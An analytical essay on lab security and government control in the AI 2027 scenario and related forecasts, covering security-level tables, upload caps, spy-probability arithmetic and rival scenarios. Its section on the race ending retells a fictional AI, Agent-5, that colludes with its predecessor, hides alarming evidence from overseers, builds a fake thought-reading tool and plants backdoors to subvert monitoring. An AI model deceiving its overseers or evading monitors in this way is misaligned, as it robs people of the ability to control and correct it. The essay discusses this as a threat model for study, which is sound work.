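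The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by two members' votes. *AI 2027* doesn't specify how the officials or the executives voted. Its summary notes that both groups would lose a great deal of power by slowing down. Putting officials on the committee therefore did not guarantee a more cautious decision.

### The race ending: safe from China, open to the model

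After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick changes to Agent-4 and the warning signs disappear, though the problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November and has its older models monitor it. Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and the other monitors are too weak to follow what Agent-5 does. Agent-2, the oldest monitor, does most of the monitoring. According to a footnote, Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent system.

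Agent-5 also deceives the Oversight Committee. It has read the company's emails and messages and can predict what evidence would alarm the members, so it makes sure they never see any. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test, then wrongly reports that Agent-5 means no harm. The committee is delighted with Agent-5 and gives it more freedom.

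In December senior officials begin using Agent-5 for classified work. They run it on small, specially protected clusters, with copies trained to keep secrets. These are ordinary government precautions that would work against an outside spy, but Agent-5 has built hidden weaknesses into these copies that let them pass important secrets to other copies of Agent-5. By the middle of 2028 it has completely subverted the monitoring system.

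Dean, whose forecast follows this ending, expects OpenBrain to reach the highest level of protection for its weights at the end of 2027. He says this might not contain an AI, because a model inside the datacenter is well placed to notice mistakes in the defenses, and people may ask it to write most of the security code, where it can leave itself a way in. The government's measures were mostly meant to stop people from copying the model or its secrets, and they offered little protection once the company had put the model in charge of its own security.

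### The slowdown ending: a merger under the Defense Production Act

When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. The copies then have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers who specialize in keeping AI under control, quintupling its expertise in that field. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and collect enough evidence for OpenBrain to shut the model down. They then help build Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can follow.

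For this, OpenBrain had to open its silo to newcomers, after the government had spent a year trying to shrink it. AI 2027 says that the company vetted the first group quickly but doesn't explain how. Even expedited clearances had taken up to two months in the spring. Hundreds more people joined in the winter. If one of the newcomers had been a spy, the slowdown might have given China the secrets that the wiretaps had cut off.

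OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent while rebuilding, and in November the President tries to restore it. He negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five largest and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American owners hold another 20%, but according to a footnote, OpenBrain can't easily use it because it is scattered among small clusters, busy with critical work, or too hard to bring up to the required security standard.

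Even with the Act's powers, the merger works because the companies consent. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computers. In exchange, they and much of their staff get positions in the enlarged OpenBrain. AI 2027 warns in an earlier footnote that a seizure against the chief executives' will would be a political and legal nightmare.

The enlarged Oversight Committee has between five and ten executives and as many officials, including the President. Its members now worry that whoever among them controls the AIs might use them to take over the country, and a few have thought about doing so. The full committee must therefore approve any change to the written rules that the models follow. Every member can also read the records of all conversations with the models, except those of ordinary customers. These precautions guard against insider threats from the people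 in charge, and they are the first measures in the story to limit what the government itself could do with OpenBrain's AI.

### Government by contract

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes the outcome as a "defense-contractor-like relationship" that stops short of full nationalization. Congress passes no law on AI lab security in either ending. In July, OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President is on OpenBrain's side. The first purchase, the February requirements, the clearances and the Oversight Committee all come from one contract with one company.

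This is a plausible choice for an administration in a hurry, because it can amend a contract within weeks, without a vote in Congress or a public explanation of what the company has built. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study that compares past technology projects, found that those led by the US government were most often consortia and private contracts.

The type of contract also has a close parallel. In June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, the Pentagon gave OpenAI an Other Transaction agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the website Ithildin. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes clauses requiring AI companies to forecast the risks of coming models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". OpenBrain's briefing on Agent-2 serves much the same purpose. Neither example shows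 that officials could use such an agreement to help run a company.

OpenBrain could in theory refuse each new demand and give up the government's business, but it signs because its leaders want to keep the President's favor and believe he could stop them. The contract is at first an ordinary condition of sale, but by October the same contract gives the government direct control, and officials help manage the company.

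The government relies on a contract with OpenBrain, which does not bind other companies. AI 2027 applies some of the May measures to OpenBrain's competitors as well, but does not explain what obliges them to comply. This does little harm in the story, because by July the competitors are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and China already has Agent-2. If several companies had had equally good models, spies could have stolen one from the company with the weakest security. The authorization scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe would avoid part of this problem, since it would cover every developer that sells to federal agencies.

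The wiretaps, which catch the last spy, have the least clear legal basis of these measures. A company can make its staff agree to monitoring on its own computers and phones, but the government would normally need a court order to listen to their private calls, and AI 2027 mentions none.

### China's guarded zone

The Chinese government acts sooner and doesn't need a contract. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, decides that China can no longer ignore the race and begins to nationalize AI research. At first the companies only have to share ideas. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their datacenters, and over the following months the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent.

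The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone around the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge datacenter and secure offices and housing for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there, and by February 2027 the zone holds 40% of the country's AI computing power. It is already air-gapped and divided into silos, so the American cyberattacks that follow the theft of Agent-2 do no serious immediate damage. OpenBrain is still deciding which of its own connections it can do without.

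Dean gives two reasons for China's head start: a single site is easier to isolate than campuses spread across a continent, and China's leaders fear sabotage. They expect the US to use its better AI to attack their project, so they protect the datacenter early, before they have a model worth stealing.

China is much slower to protect its algorithmic secrets, and Dean thinks this is reasonable. As long as DeepCent is six months behind, OpenBrain could learn little from it, and Chinese companies gain more by sharing ideas freely with one another. Once the stolen weights have closed most of the gap, the Chinese government separates the researchers into silos and watches them closely. Dean expects it to remove the last American spy in May 2027, three months before the wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy.

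Concentrating the work means that a single failure could stop most of it, so DeepCent adds internal checks and backups, which take time. It must also repeatedly test its training data in case American hackers have tampered with it. In the slowdown ending, these precautions and the attacks themselves slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and by 40% two months later. The air gap still hinders direct attacks, so the Americans' best remaining targets are outside the datacenter's network: the chips on their way to the zone, the zone's power supply and the few people who work there.

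In AI 2027, the sealed workplaces that Aschenbrenner wanted for American researchers appear first in China. OpenBrain's employees have security clearances by the summer of 2027 and are wiretapped by August, but AI 2027 keeps them in San Francisco through the end of that year. Dean expects the US to wait until 2028 to relocate its researchers and air-gap their work.

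## What numbers lie behind the security levels in AI 2027?

Romeo Dean published *Security Forecast* alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 to justify the story's security ratings. Following the race ending, he rated OpenBrain and DeepCent at six dates from December 2024 to December 2027, with separate ratings for model weights and algorithmic secrets. He based the ratings on trends, guesses about incentives and two small polls of people at AI security workshops, and he warns that many of the predictions are highly uncertain.

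### How Dean defines the levels

Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but gave each security level a numerical test. A lab is at WSL3 if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of RAND's third class, such as a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, from stealing the weights of its best model in under two months. The other levels apply the same test to RAND's other classes.

Dean's test is stricter than RAND's because it requires 95%, and RAND's cautious wording for SL5 implies much less. It is more lenient about time, because RAND's top attackers may work for years, while a lab can pass Dean's test even if the same attackers would succeed in the third month. A two-month window makes sense in a story where OpenBrain builds a much better model every few months. If progress were several times slower, as AI 2027 says it could be, a model would stay valuable for longer and the window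 would be too short.

The 95% also seems to apply to a single attempt. If a state made ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time.

The test for secrets starts from the ten most useful kilobytes of text (about 1,700 words) that a lab has produced in the past month, whether code or plain language. A lab reaches a given SSL if it has a 95% chance of keeping the matching attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of this, or about 170 words. No lab ranks its knowledge this way, so nobody could apply the test exactly. The test also covers only the past month's secrets, so a lab that had lost everything older could still be at SSL5.

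### The path to December 2027

| Date | Size of the best model | OpenBrain WSL | DeepCent WSL | OpenBrain SSL | DeepCent SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 TB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

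The decimals show progress toward the next level. OpenBrain, at 3.8 in April 2027, is still at WSL3.

Dean thinks insider access kept companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in 2024, because he assumes about 1,000 employees could use the weights in their daily work. To reach WSL3, a lab mainly has to restrict the fast internet connections leaving its datacenters. He expects the next two levels to take about 12 months in either country, even with the government treating the work as a top priority and AI systems better than any human at cybersecurity.

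China reaches that level a few months earlier, mainly because it starts improving its security earlier. DeepCent has almost no security at first, since Chinese companies publish their weights, but it climbs more than two levels in 2026, when the state steps in. OpenBrain gets similar help only in 2027. China's single main site and its fear of sabotage then help it stay ahead.

China's lead on secrets is brief. DeepCent passes OpenBrain in mid-2027, then falls behind again because OpenBrain has better AI to watch its staff.

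The last SSL figure for OpenBrain conflicts with Dean's own text, which puts SSL5 in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

### Capping uploads

The upload cap a lab needs depends on the size of the file and how long it has to stay safe. Suppose a lab wants copying a 10-terabyte model over the network to take at least 90 days. Sending 10 trillion bytes in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, requires about 1.3 megabytes a second without a break. If the datacenter's outgoing connections can't carry more than that in total, the theft will take 90 days even if nobody notices it. For Dean's two-month window, the limit would be about 1.9 megabytes a second.

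In *AI 2027*, the thieves steal Agent-2 from a datacenter that can send about 100 gigabytes a second. They take a 3-terabyte file in pieces from about 25 servers, keeping each server below one gigabyte a second to avoid a spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. With a cap of 1.3 megabytes a second, they would have needed 27 days.

The cap barely restricts a lab that uses the model only for its own research. At 1.3 megabytes a second, the datacenter can still send out more than 200,000 words of text every second, far more than the lab's researchers could read. But it would seriously limit a public service. If each customer received 50 words a second, the connection could serve only about 4,000 customers at once.

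The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from the leading labs, has made limits on outgoing data central to its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A lab would keep its weights in isolated clusters called weight enclaves, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave them. The limit is meant to hold even if every other defense fails. Labs could save bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answers. The standard explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send. Where that is false, the lab needs other controls.

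The draft also describes the drawbacks of a cap. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and anything too large for the connection has to be moved on encrypted disks. The draft warns that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, as OpenBrain does. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would not stop thieves but would severely hamper legitimate users.

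A cap also has to tighten as models shrink. Dean expects automated research to produce better models in smaller files, with the best one down to 5 terabytes by December 2027. At 1.3 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in 45 days, which is within the two-month window. Compressing a 10-terabyte file to half its size would have the same effect. A thief might instead use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a large number of the original model's answers. The answers take up far less space than the weights, so a cap chosen to protect the weights might not stop this.

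### Counting spies

At 1.3 megabytes a second, one kilobyte of secrets leaves the datacenter in less than a thousandth of a second. Dean compares that kilobyte with the two terabytes a month that a thief might need to move to steal weights, and puts the difference at a factor of about a million. The correct factor is about two billion (2 trillion bytes divided by a thousand), so his argument is stronger than he makes it look.

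A lab therefore has to rely on its people to protect its secrets. Dean thought even a fairly amateur attacker might get important secrets from a lab in 2025, perhaps by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. For the later years he counts privileged staff, who may see more than a tenth of the most useful recent material, and compromised staff, the privileged staff who are leaking it to the other side, willingly or under coercion.

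| Date | OpenBrain: privileged | OpenBrain: compromised | DeepCent: privileged | DeepCent: compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 1 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of OpenBrain's privileged staff are compromised, which he says roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. He raises this to 1% in 2026 as foreign governments take more interest. OpenBrain can then cut its privileged staff by 95% in a year because AI has taken over much of the research.

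Smaller teams are less likely to contain a spy. If each person independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that a team of *n* people contains no spy is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of staff compromised | At least one spy among 200 | At least one spy among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 39% |

Dean's figure of zero spies in December 2027 is therefore optimistic. Even at the lower rate of 0.5%, which Dean takes from the Manhattan Project, a team of 100 would have a 39% chance of including a spy. To reduce that chance to 5%, the lab would need a rate of about one in 2,000, a tenth as high. At 0.5%, it could share its secrets with only ten people to keep the chance at 5%. SSL5 is less demanding than this if the lab can catch a spy before a kilobyte gets out, and Dean expects the lab to rely mainly on AI surveillance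 for that.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A spy may recruit friends, so compromised people may cluster in the same teams. For the same average number of spies, clustering makes it more likely that a team has none, so the table would overstate the danger. But a foreign agency that has lost most of its sources will probably try harder to recruit the 100 people who still know the secrets, which would raise the share of spies among them just as the lab was cutting the number of people with access.

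### Weights first, or secrets first?

Dean expects OpenBrain's weights to be better protected than its secrets at every date before the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that secrets need AGI-level security "years before" weights do. Both could be right, because Dean is predicting what labs will do and Aschenbrenner is arguing about what they should do.

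Dean's order disrupts labs' work less, so they have an obvious reason to follow it. Protecting weights mostly requires a lab to restrict what its computers can do, while protecting secrets requires it to restrict conversations, travel and access to documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that, at the top levels, protecting secrets will conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights will.

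Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also argue that a lab can't put off protecting its weights, because a thief can sometimes infer from them the methods used to make the model. They therefore treat protection for secrets as an addition to suitable protection for weights. They allow that a lab might choose level 4 for weights and only level 2 for secrets if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

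Aschenbrenner has the better argument about what a thief could use first, and his order is less hopeless than Dean's figures suggest. If only 30 people knew the details of a breakthrough, in line with his guess of dozens, and each had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among them would be about 14%. A lab could divide its staff this way without waiting for AI to replace most of its researchers.

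### What the polls can show

Dean took several of his numbers from two anonymous polls. The first was at a workshop at FAR.Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley, on November 16, 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered. The second was at an online session with ten participants on January 23, 2025. Dean reports a 90% response rate for that one, which would mean nine people answered.

| Question | Poll | Result |
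|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 2024 | 21 agree, 4 neutral, 2 disagree |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 2024 | 17 agree, 5 neutral, 5 disagree |
| If AI security were the top defense priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take under six months | 2024 | 6 agree, 6 neutral, 15 disagree |
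| At least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project, even if selected to avoid this | 2025 | 51% |
| The same for a Chinese government project | 2025 | 32% |
| The US government learns within a month of a theft of weights in 2027 | 2025 | 47% |
| After learning that China stole a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the US urgently raises security to SL5 within six months | 2025 | 33% |
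| OpenAI's Stargate datacenter, or one of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 2025 | 42% |

Anonymity lets people who work at a lab or for the government admit that their employer's security is poor, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the participants knew. People who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about it than other security experts. Dean doesn't say whether the percentages from the second poll are means or medians. If they are means, one participant could have moved any of them by as much as ten points.

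The results are reasonable evidence that people close to the problem expected a theft and thought SL5 would be hard, but poor evidence for exact dates. The question about companies and SL5 also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for agreeing. Someone could think that companies won't spend the money, in which case a law might be enough, or that companies lack the skills, in which case the government would have to help.

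The participants gave a 51% chance that an American team of 200 people would include at least one spy. If the cases are independent, this implies that each person has about a 0.36% chance of being compromised. The figure for the Chinese project is 0.19%. The participants therefore expected the rate in a carefully selected American team to be only somewhat lower than the 0.5% that Dean assumes for the Manhattan Project.

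### Twelve months or several years?

Dean based his 12-month estimate for moving from WSL3 to WSL5 on the second poll. Participants gave a 33% chance that the government would raise security to SL5 within six months of discovering a theft, and he writes that he "therefore" estimates 12, without giving any further calculation. The poll suggests that six months is probably too short, but it doesn't distinguish between one year and four. Dean also raised the 42% chance of a large SL5 cluster before 2028 because AI improves faster and the government steps in earlier in his scenario than the participants expected.

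Other published estimates are mostly longer. RAND thought in 2024 that some measures for SL5 might take years. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish reported a suggestion from RAND's early work that the research alone might take up to five years, though he said he didn't know enough to judge it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the US would "still be years away" from being able to do it. He proposes a national program lasting two to three years, beginning with small prototype datacenters that run models but don't train them. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

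The SL5 Task Force at first aimed to give labs the option of SL5 within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one or two. By March 2026 the group's target was 2028 or 2029. Lower levels were unfinished too. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and one by Thiergart on SL5 in its agenda for a July workshop on datacenter security.

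Most of these estimates are for companies and agencies working at roughly a normal pace, whereas Dean assumes an emergency and very capable AI. The Task Force separates the work into years of preparation and a final step, which a lab should be able to complete within six months of deciding to. Dean's 12-month estimate would be believable if OpenBrain had done the preparation by early 2027. *AI 2027* describes no such preparation, and OpenBrain starts with campuses spread across the country.

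AI could probably speed up some of the preparation by finding weaknesses in software, rewriting code and monitoring staff much faster than people can. Buildings and chips are harder to speed up. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires AI chips to protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and it identifies gaps in the chips on sale when it was written. It warns that such features take years to develop and that a lab has to approach chip makers early in the design process. A president who made security the top priority in February 2027 could not have chips with new protections installed throughout OpenBrain's datacenters by December.

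WSL5 at the end of 2027 is therefore one of the least well supported numbers in the forecast, and 2028 or 2029 would be more plausible even with a determined government. That delay would matter most for the models that automate AI research. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that on the default path, AI will likely automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Dean's faster schedule has the same problem, since OpenBrain finishes both Agent-3 and Agent-4 before its weights reach WSL5.

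## What do other scenarios and exercises of the period depict?

Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team both expect the US government to take charge of lab security by about 2027 or 2028. Other writers of the period disagree about whether it would, what would prompt it to, and whether a heavily guarded American project would be good.

### Labs that spies have already entered

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closest to Aschenbrenner's view. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. They spent a year working out how the US government could build superintelligence in a secure national project, and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly"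 penetrated every leading American lab, and that other powers probably have too.

Much of the evidence comes from people inside the labs. During an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models and that executives at some labs were shutting down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was really the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

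In the public cases they cite, a Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a Google engineer took AI secrets, and Chinese state hackers got into Microsoft's cloud, but none of these cases was a theft of a leading model's weights. Some of their sources were whistleblowers, who probably rate their employers' security lower than their colleagues do. The public cases make it quite believable that spies had some access to every major lab, but the claim that they regularly stole weights rests on anonymous accounts.

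American agencies may know less about the labs than China does. Harris and Harris point out that the Constitution limits US spying on American companies, while China faces no such limit. A former researcher told them that labs crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. Harris and Harris conclude that the US has no lead over China until it secures the labs.

National security professionals described how the race to superintelligence might end. An American lab gets close, and China copies what it needs, sabotages the lab in a way it can deny, and has its own companies finish the work. In *AI 2027*, China also steals a model, but the US carries out most of the sabotage that follows.

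According to Harris and Harris, most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese spies. A former OpenAI researcher guessed to them that this was because OpenAI's leaders know China has probably got in but expect only a minor penalty for it, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. If the guess is right, serious penalties might change OpenAI's behavior far more than advice from officials, which would have little effect.

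### What a national project would inherit

A government that took over the labs would also take over their buildings and equipment. In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a datacenter that housed a large cloud company's AI clusters, with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The datacenter's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the facility's value at $2 billion and the cost of the attack at $20,000 to $30,000. They redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate, but they say that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

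RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, so they would not capture this weakness. A lab could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose half a year of work to a saboteur.

The equipment inside is harder to fix. China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that datacenters need. Harris and Harris say that most transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also worry about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. These chips keep running when the server is off and have privileged access to the rest of the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them, and Harris and Harris assume that China is already trying to infiltrate it.

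They don't think a lab can solve the problem by inspecting parts on arrival. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was controlling the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installation of every component. Moving production to the US or its allies would take years. If they are right, this is another reason to doubt Dean's forecast of WSL5 by the end of 2027, because OpenBrain's existing datacenters would already be full of suspect parts.

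Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible and that too much caution could lose the race. They propose the more modest aim of making any attack on a datacenter traceable to the country behind it, so that the US can threaten to retaliate. This could deter a rival from sabotaging a datacenter, but it would do less to deter spies from copying files, because the US can't retaliate for a theft it never detects.

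Former special forces operators would help design new datacenters, in coordination with the government. Engineers would start with small prototypes, perhaps a single AI chip or a group of eight, let testers break in, and fix the faults before building anything larger. Harris and Harris were planning for training runs between 2026 and 2028, and thought in April 2025 that the US might need to start building a fully secure datacenter within months.

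They are less definite about who would be in charge. They mention nationalization, research contracts, and arm's-length government funding, but decline to choose among them. A researcher at one lab privately urged them to recommend nationalization before they published their previous report in March 2024, months before Aschenbrenner's essays.

### Officials who hear about AGI and do little

Harris and Harris expect the government to realize suddenly that a national project is needed. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a story from early 2025, gives reasons why that might not happen. In it, Anthropic's leaders brief President Trump and other senior officials in late 2027 on Claude Epic, a fictional model they believe is AGI. The officials don't see why the model is important. AI had already transformed programming in 2026, and people in Silicon Valley had told them then that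 this was "the singularity", so they see Claude Epic as just another model.

They have also heard conflicting accounts. Google and OpenAI describe AGI as a gradual spread of useful software that will help the American economy. Laine gives OpenAI a selfish motive, because its chief executive wants any rapid AI self-improvement to go as far as possible inside the company before the government gets involved. OpenBrain's briefing in *AI 2027* has more effect partly because OpenBrain is far ahead of its American competitors, so nobody with an equally good model contradicts it.

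Laine's companies therefore keep running their own security. Anthropic protects its weights extremely well for a private company, so attackers turn to OpenAI instead. Theft matters less here than in *AI 2027* because a stolen model can't give a rival a sudden, decisive lead. Models that anyone can download stay within a year of the best ones from 2025 to 2027, and AI systems that do AI research still have to wait for expensive experiments.

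The government still influences AI companies in *A History of the Future* because they need permits for datacenters and power connections, want to avoid tariffs on chips, and compete for Pentagon contracts. They usually follow officials' hints. These hints are formally only advice, the lightest of the three degrees of state involvement, but a company that ignored them could lose its power supply or its contracts. A government could tighten lab security this way without issuing an order, passing a law or amending a contract, any of which outsiders might notice.

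Laine also expects AI to make software much safer. In the scenario, AI systems can by 2028 prove mathematically, within minutes, that a program does exactly what it should, provided the processor works correctly. Labs with such tools would need less government help against hackers. The tools would not stop a bribed employee or reveal a chip tampered with in the factory, the threats that worry Harris and Harris.

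In the story, no government takes over the labs in the years to 2029. But Laine doesn't think politicians would stay passive forever, and told a reader that they are "pretty good at recognising a serious threat to their power". On that view, officials might act to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and take over the labs' security as a side effect.

Canadian officials considered the same period from the perspective of a country outside the AI race. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes an exercise held in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people from government, AI research and industry spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed in how quickly AI improved, whether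 people could control it, and how many developers were at the frontier.

In the mildest scenario, AI stalls at its current level. In the next, it advances but stays below AGI, and society becomes dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligent systems: two or more that people can control, a single one that people can control, and one or more that nobody can control.

In their executive summary, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask governments to prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, and to require authorization before anyone develops AI above certain levels of capability. They also recommend arms control agreements and safeguards against a chief executive or political leader seizing control of the most powerful AI. State protection of the labs is not among these recommendations. The closest is to limit the spread of systems that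 could help terrorists or criminals cause a catastrophe.

Canada has less reason than the US to want American secrets kept. Cass-Beggs and da Mota associate a single controllable superintelligence with a risk of "global tyranny", and a perfectly secure American project could produce such a system. The exercise dealt much more with the dangers that different kinds of AI would create by 2030 than with how companies should protect their work before then, so it doesn't show that the participants opposed better lab security.

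### A sealed project as a target

A secure national project might also provoke an attack. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country aggressively tried to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

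The reasoning resembles nuclear deterrence. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country, so its rivals can't risk waiting. They could hack its training runs or, as a last resort, physically attack its datacenters. Since every government knows this, none has much to gain by trying for a monopoly.

The Project that Aschenbrenner expects would look very much like such an attempt. Chinese leaders who could no longer see inside it might assume the worst. Strong defenses could also make the threat of sabotage less credible, which would give China a reason to strike before the Americans finished building them.

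The datacenter visit by Harris and Harris suggests that sabotage could work. They conclude that the US should protect its own datacenters against such attacks while disrupting rival projects. China would have strong reason to do the same, and the side with better defenses would have less to fear from escalating.

*AI 2027* suggests that sabotage might not be enough, since in the scenario it only slows DeepCent. A government that thought it would lose only a few months might accept the risk and continue. A threat to bomb its datacenters would be harder to ignore, but also more likely to start a war.

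Even with deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue groups, just as states do with the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. On RAND's scale, protection against criminals and terrorists is closer to SL3 than to SL5. The state would still have a reason to set security requirements for labs, but they could be much lighter than Aschenbrenner's.

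The proposal depends on governments being able to judge how close their rivals are. Satellites can show them large datacenters, but not a new training method that fits on one page. A country might miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a datacenter that was only serving customers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest agreed protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. If rivals could negotiate such rules, they might also be able to agree on inspections, which would give them better information than spying.

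### Weights inside, methods in public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, proposed inspections of this kind in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story starts from a situation much like the one in *AI 2027*. In the late 2020s, a series of "Mythos moments", alarms like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model, convinces the US government that it is losing control. The government fears China too much to slow down alone, so it offers China a joint set of rules.

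In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments trace nearly all existing AI chips, 98.5% by the team's estimate, and move them to licensed datacenters that both may inspect. AI companies continue to own and operate the datacenters, but the two governments decide what may leave them. American and Chinese auditors check what happens inside, and guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave. No other scenario gives officials from a rival power a regular place inside American labs.

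The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement by the same team, separates datacenters that develop models from datacenters that only run them. At the development sites, a closed database holds the model weights and some of the training data, and no human, including a company's own researchers, can look at it directly. A second database contains the code, the experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone may request this material, and a public record keeps a copy of everything that leaves.

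The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second as an extra protection for the weights. Alexander writes that copying the weights over the network would take decades. But a thief using the whole connection could copy ten terabytes, the file size Dean assumed for early 2027, in about 116 days. It would take 20 years if the file were about 630 terabytes, or if the thief could use only about 1.6% of the connection. Such a small share is plausible because the plan auctions the bandwidth and publishes whatever goes out, so a thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that anyone could examine.

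The weights still have to travel from the development sites to the datacenters that serve customers, and the supplement says this requires a high-capacity connection. A spy would probably find it easier to attack that connection or those datacenters than to smuggle a model out through the public connection.

Plan A takes the opposite approach to Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets and publishes almost all of them at once. It calls protecting them at SL5 "incredibly difficult" and roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules.

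| Rule for research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Keep research inside guarded sites, but let researchers go home | 47% |
| Keep researchers on site and let no information out | 14% |

A third of the progress stays secret even when labs publish nearly everything, presumably because much of it consists of large datasets that stay in the closed database. Guarded sites reduce the share that leaks by only 20 percentage points if researchers can leave, because researchers remember what they learned. Confining them reduces it much more. These figures are guesses by people who say they are not security experts, but they suggest that moderate secrecy may have many of the drawbacks of strict secrecy and few of its benefits.

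Confinement also has a political drawback. If nobody inside may communicate with the outside world, governments and the public must trust a few auditors to judge whether the models are safe. With full publication, independent scientists could check a company's claims, and orders to build political loyalties into a model would be much harder to hide. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods that their competitors could immediately copy. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that labs should be open about "everything but the model weights".

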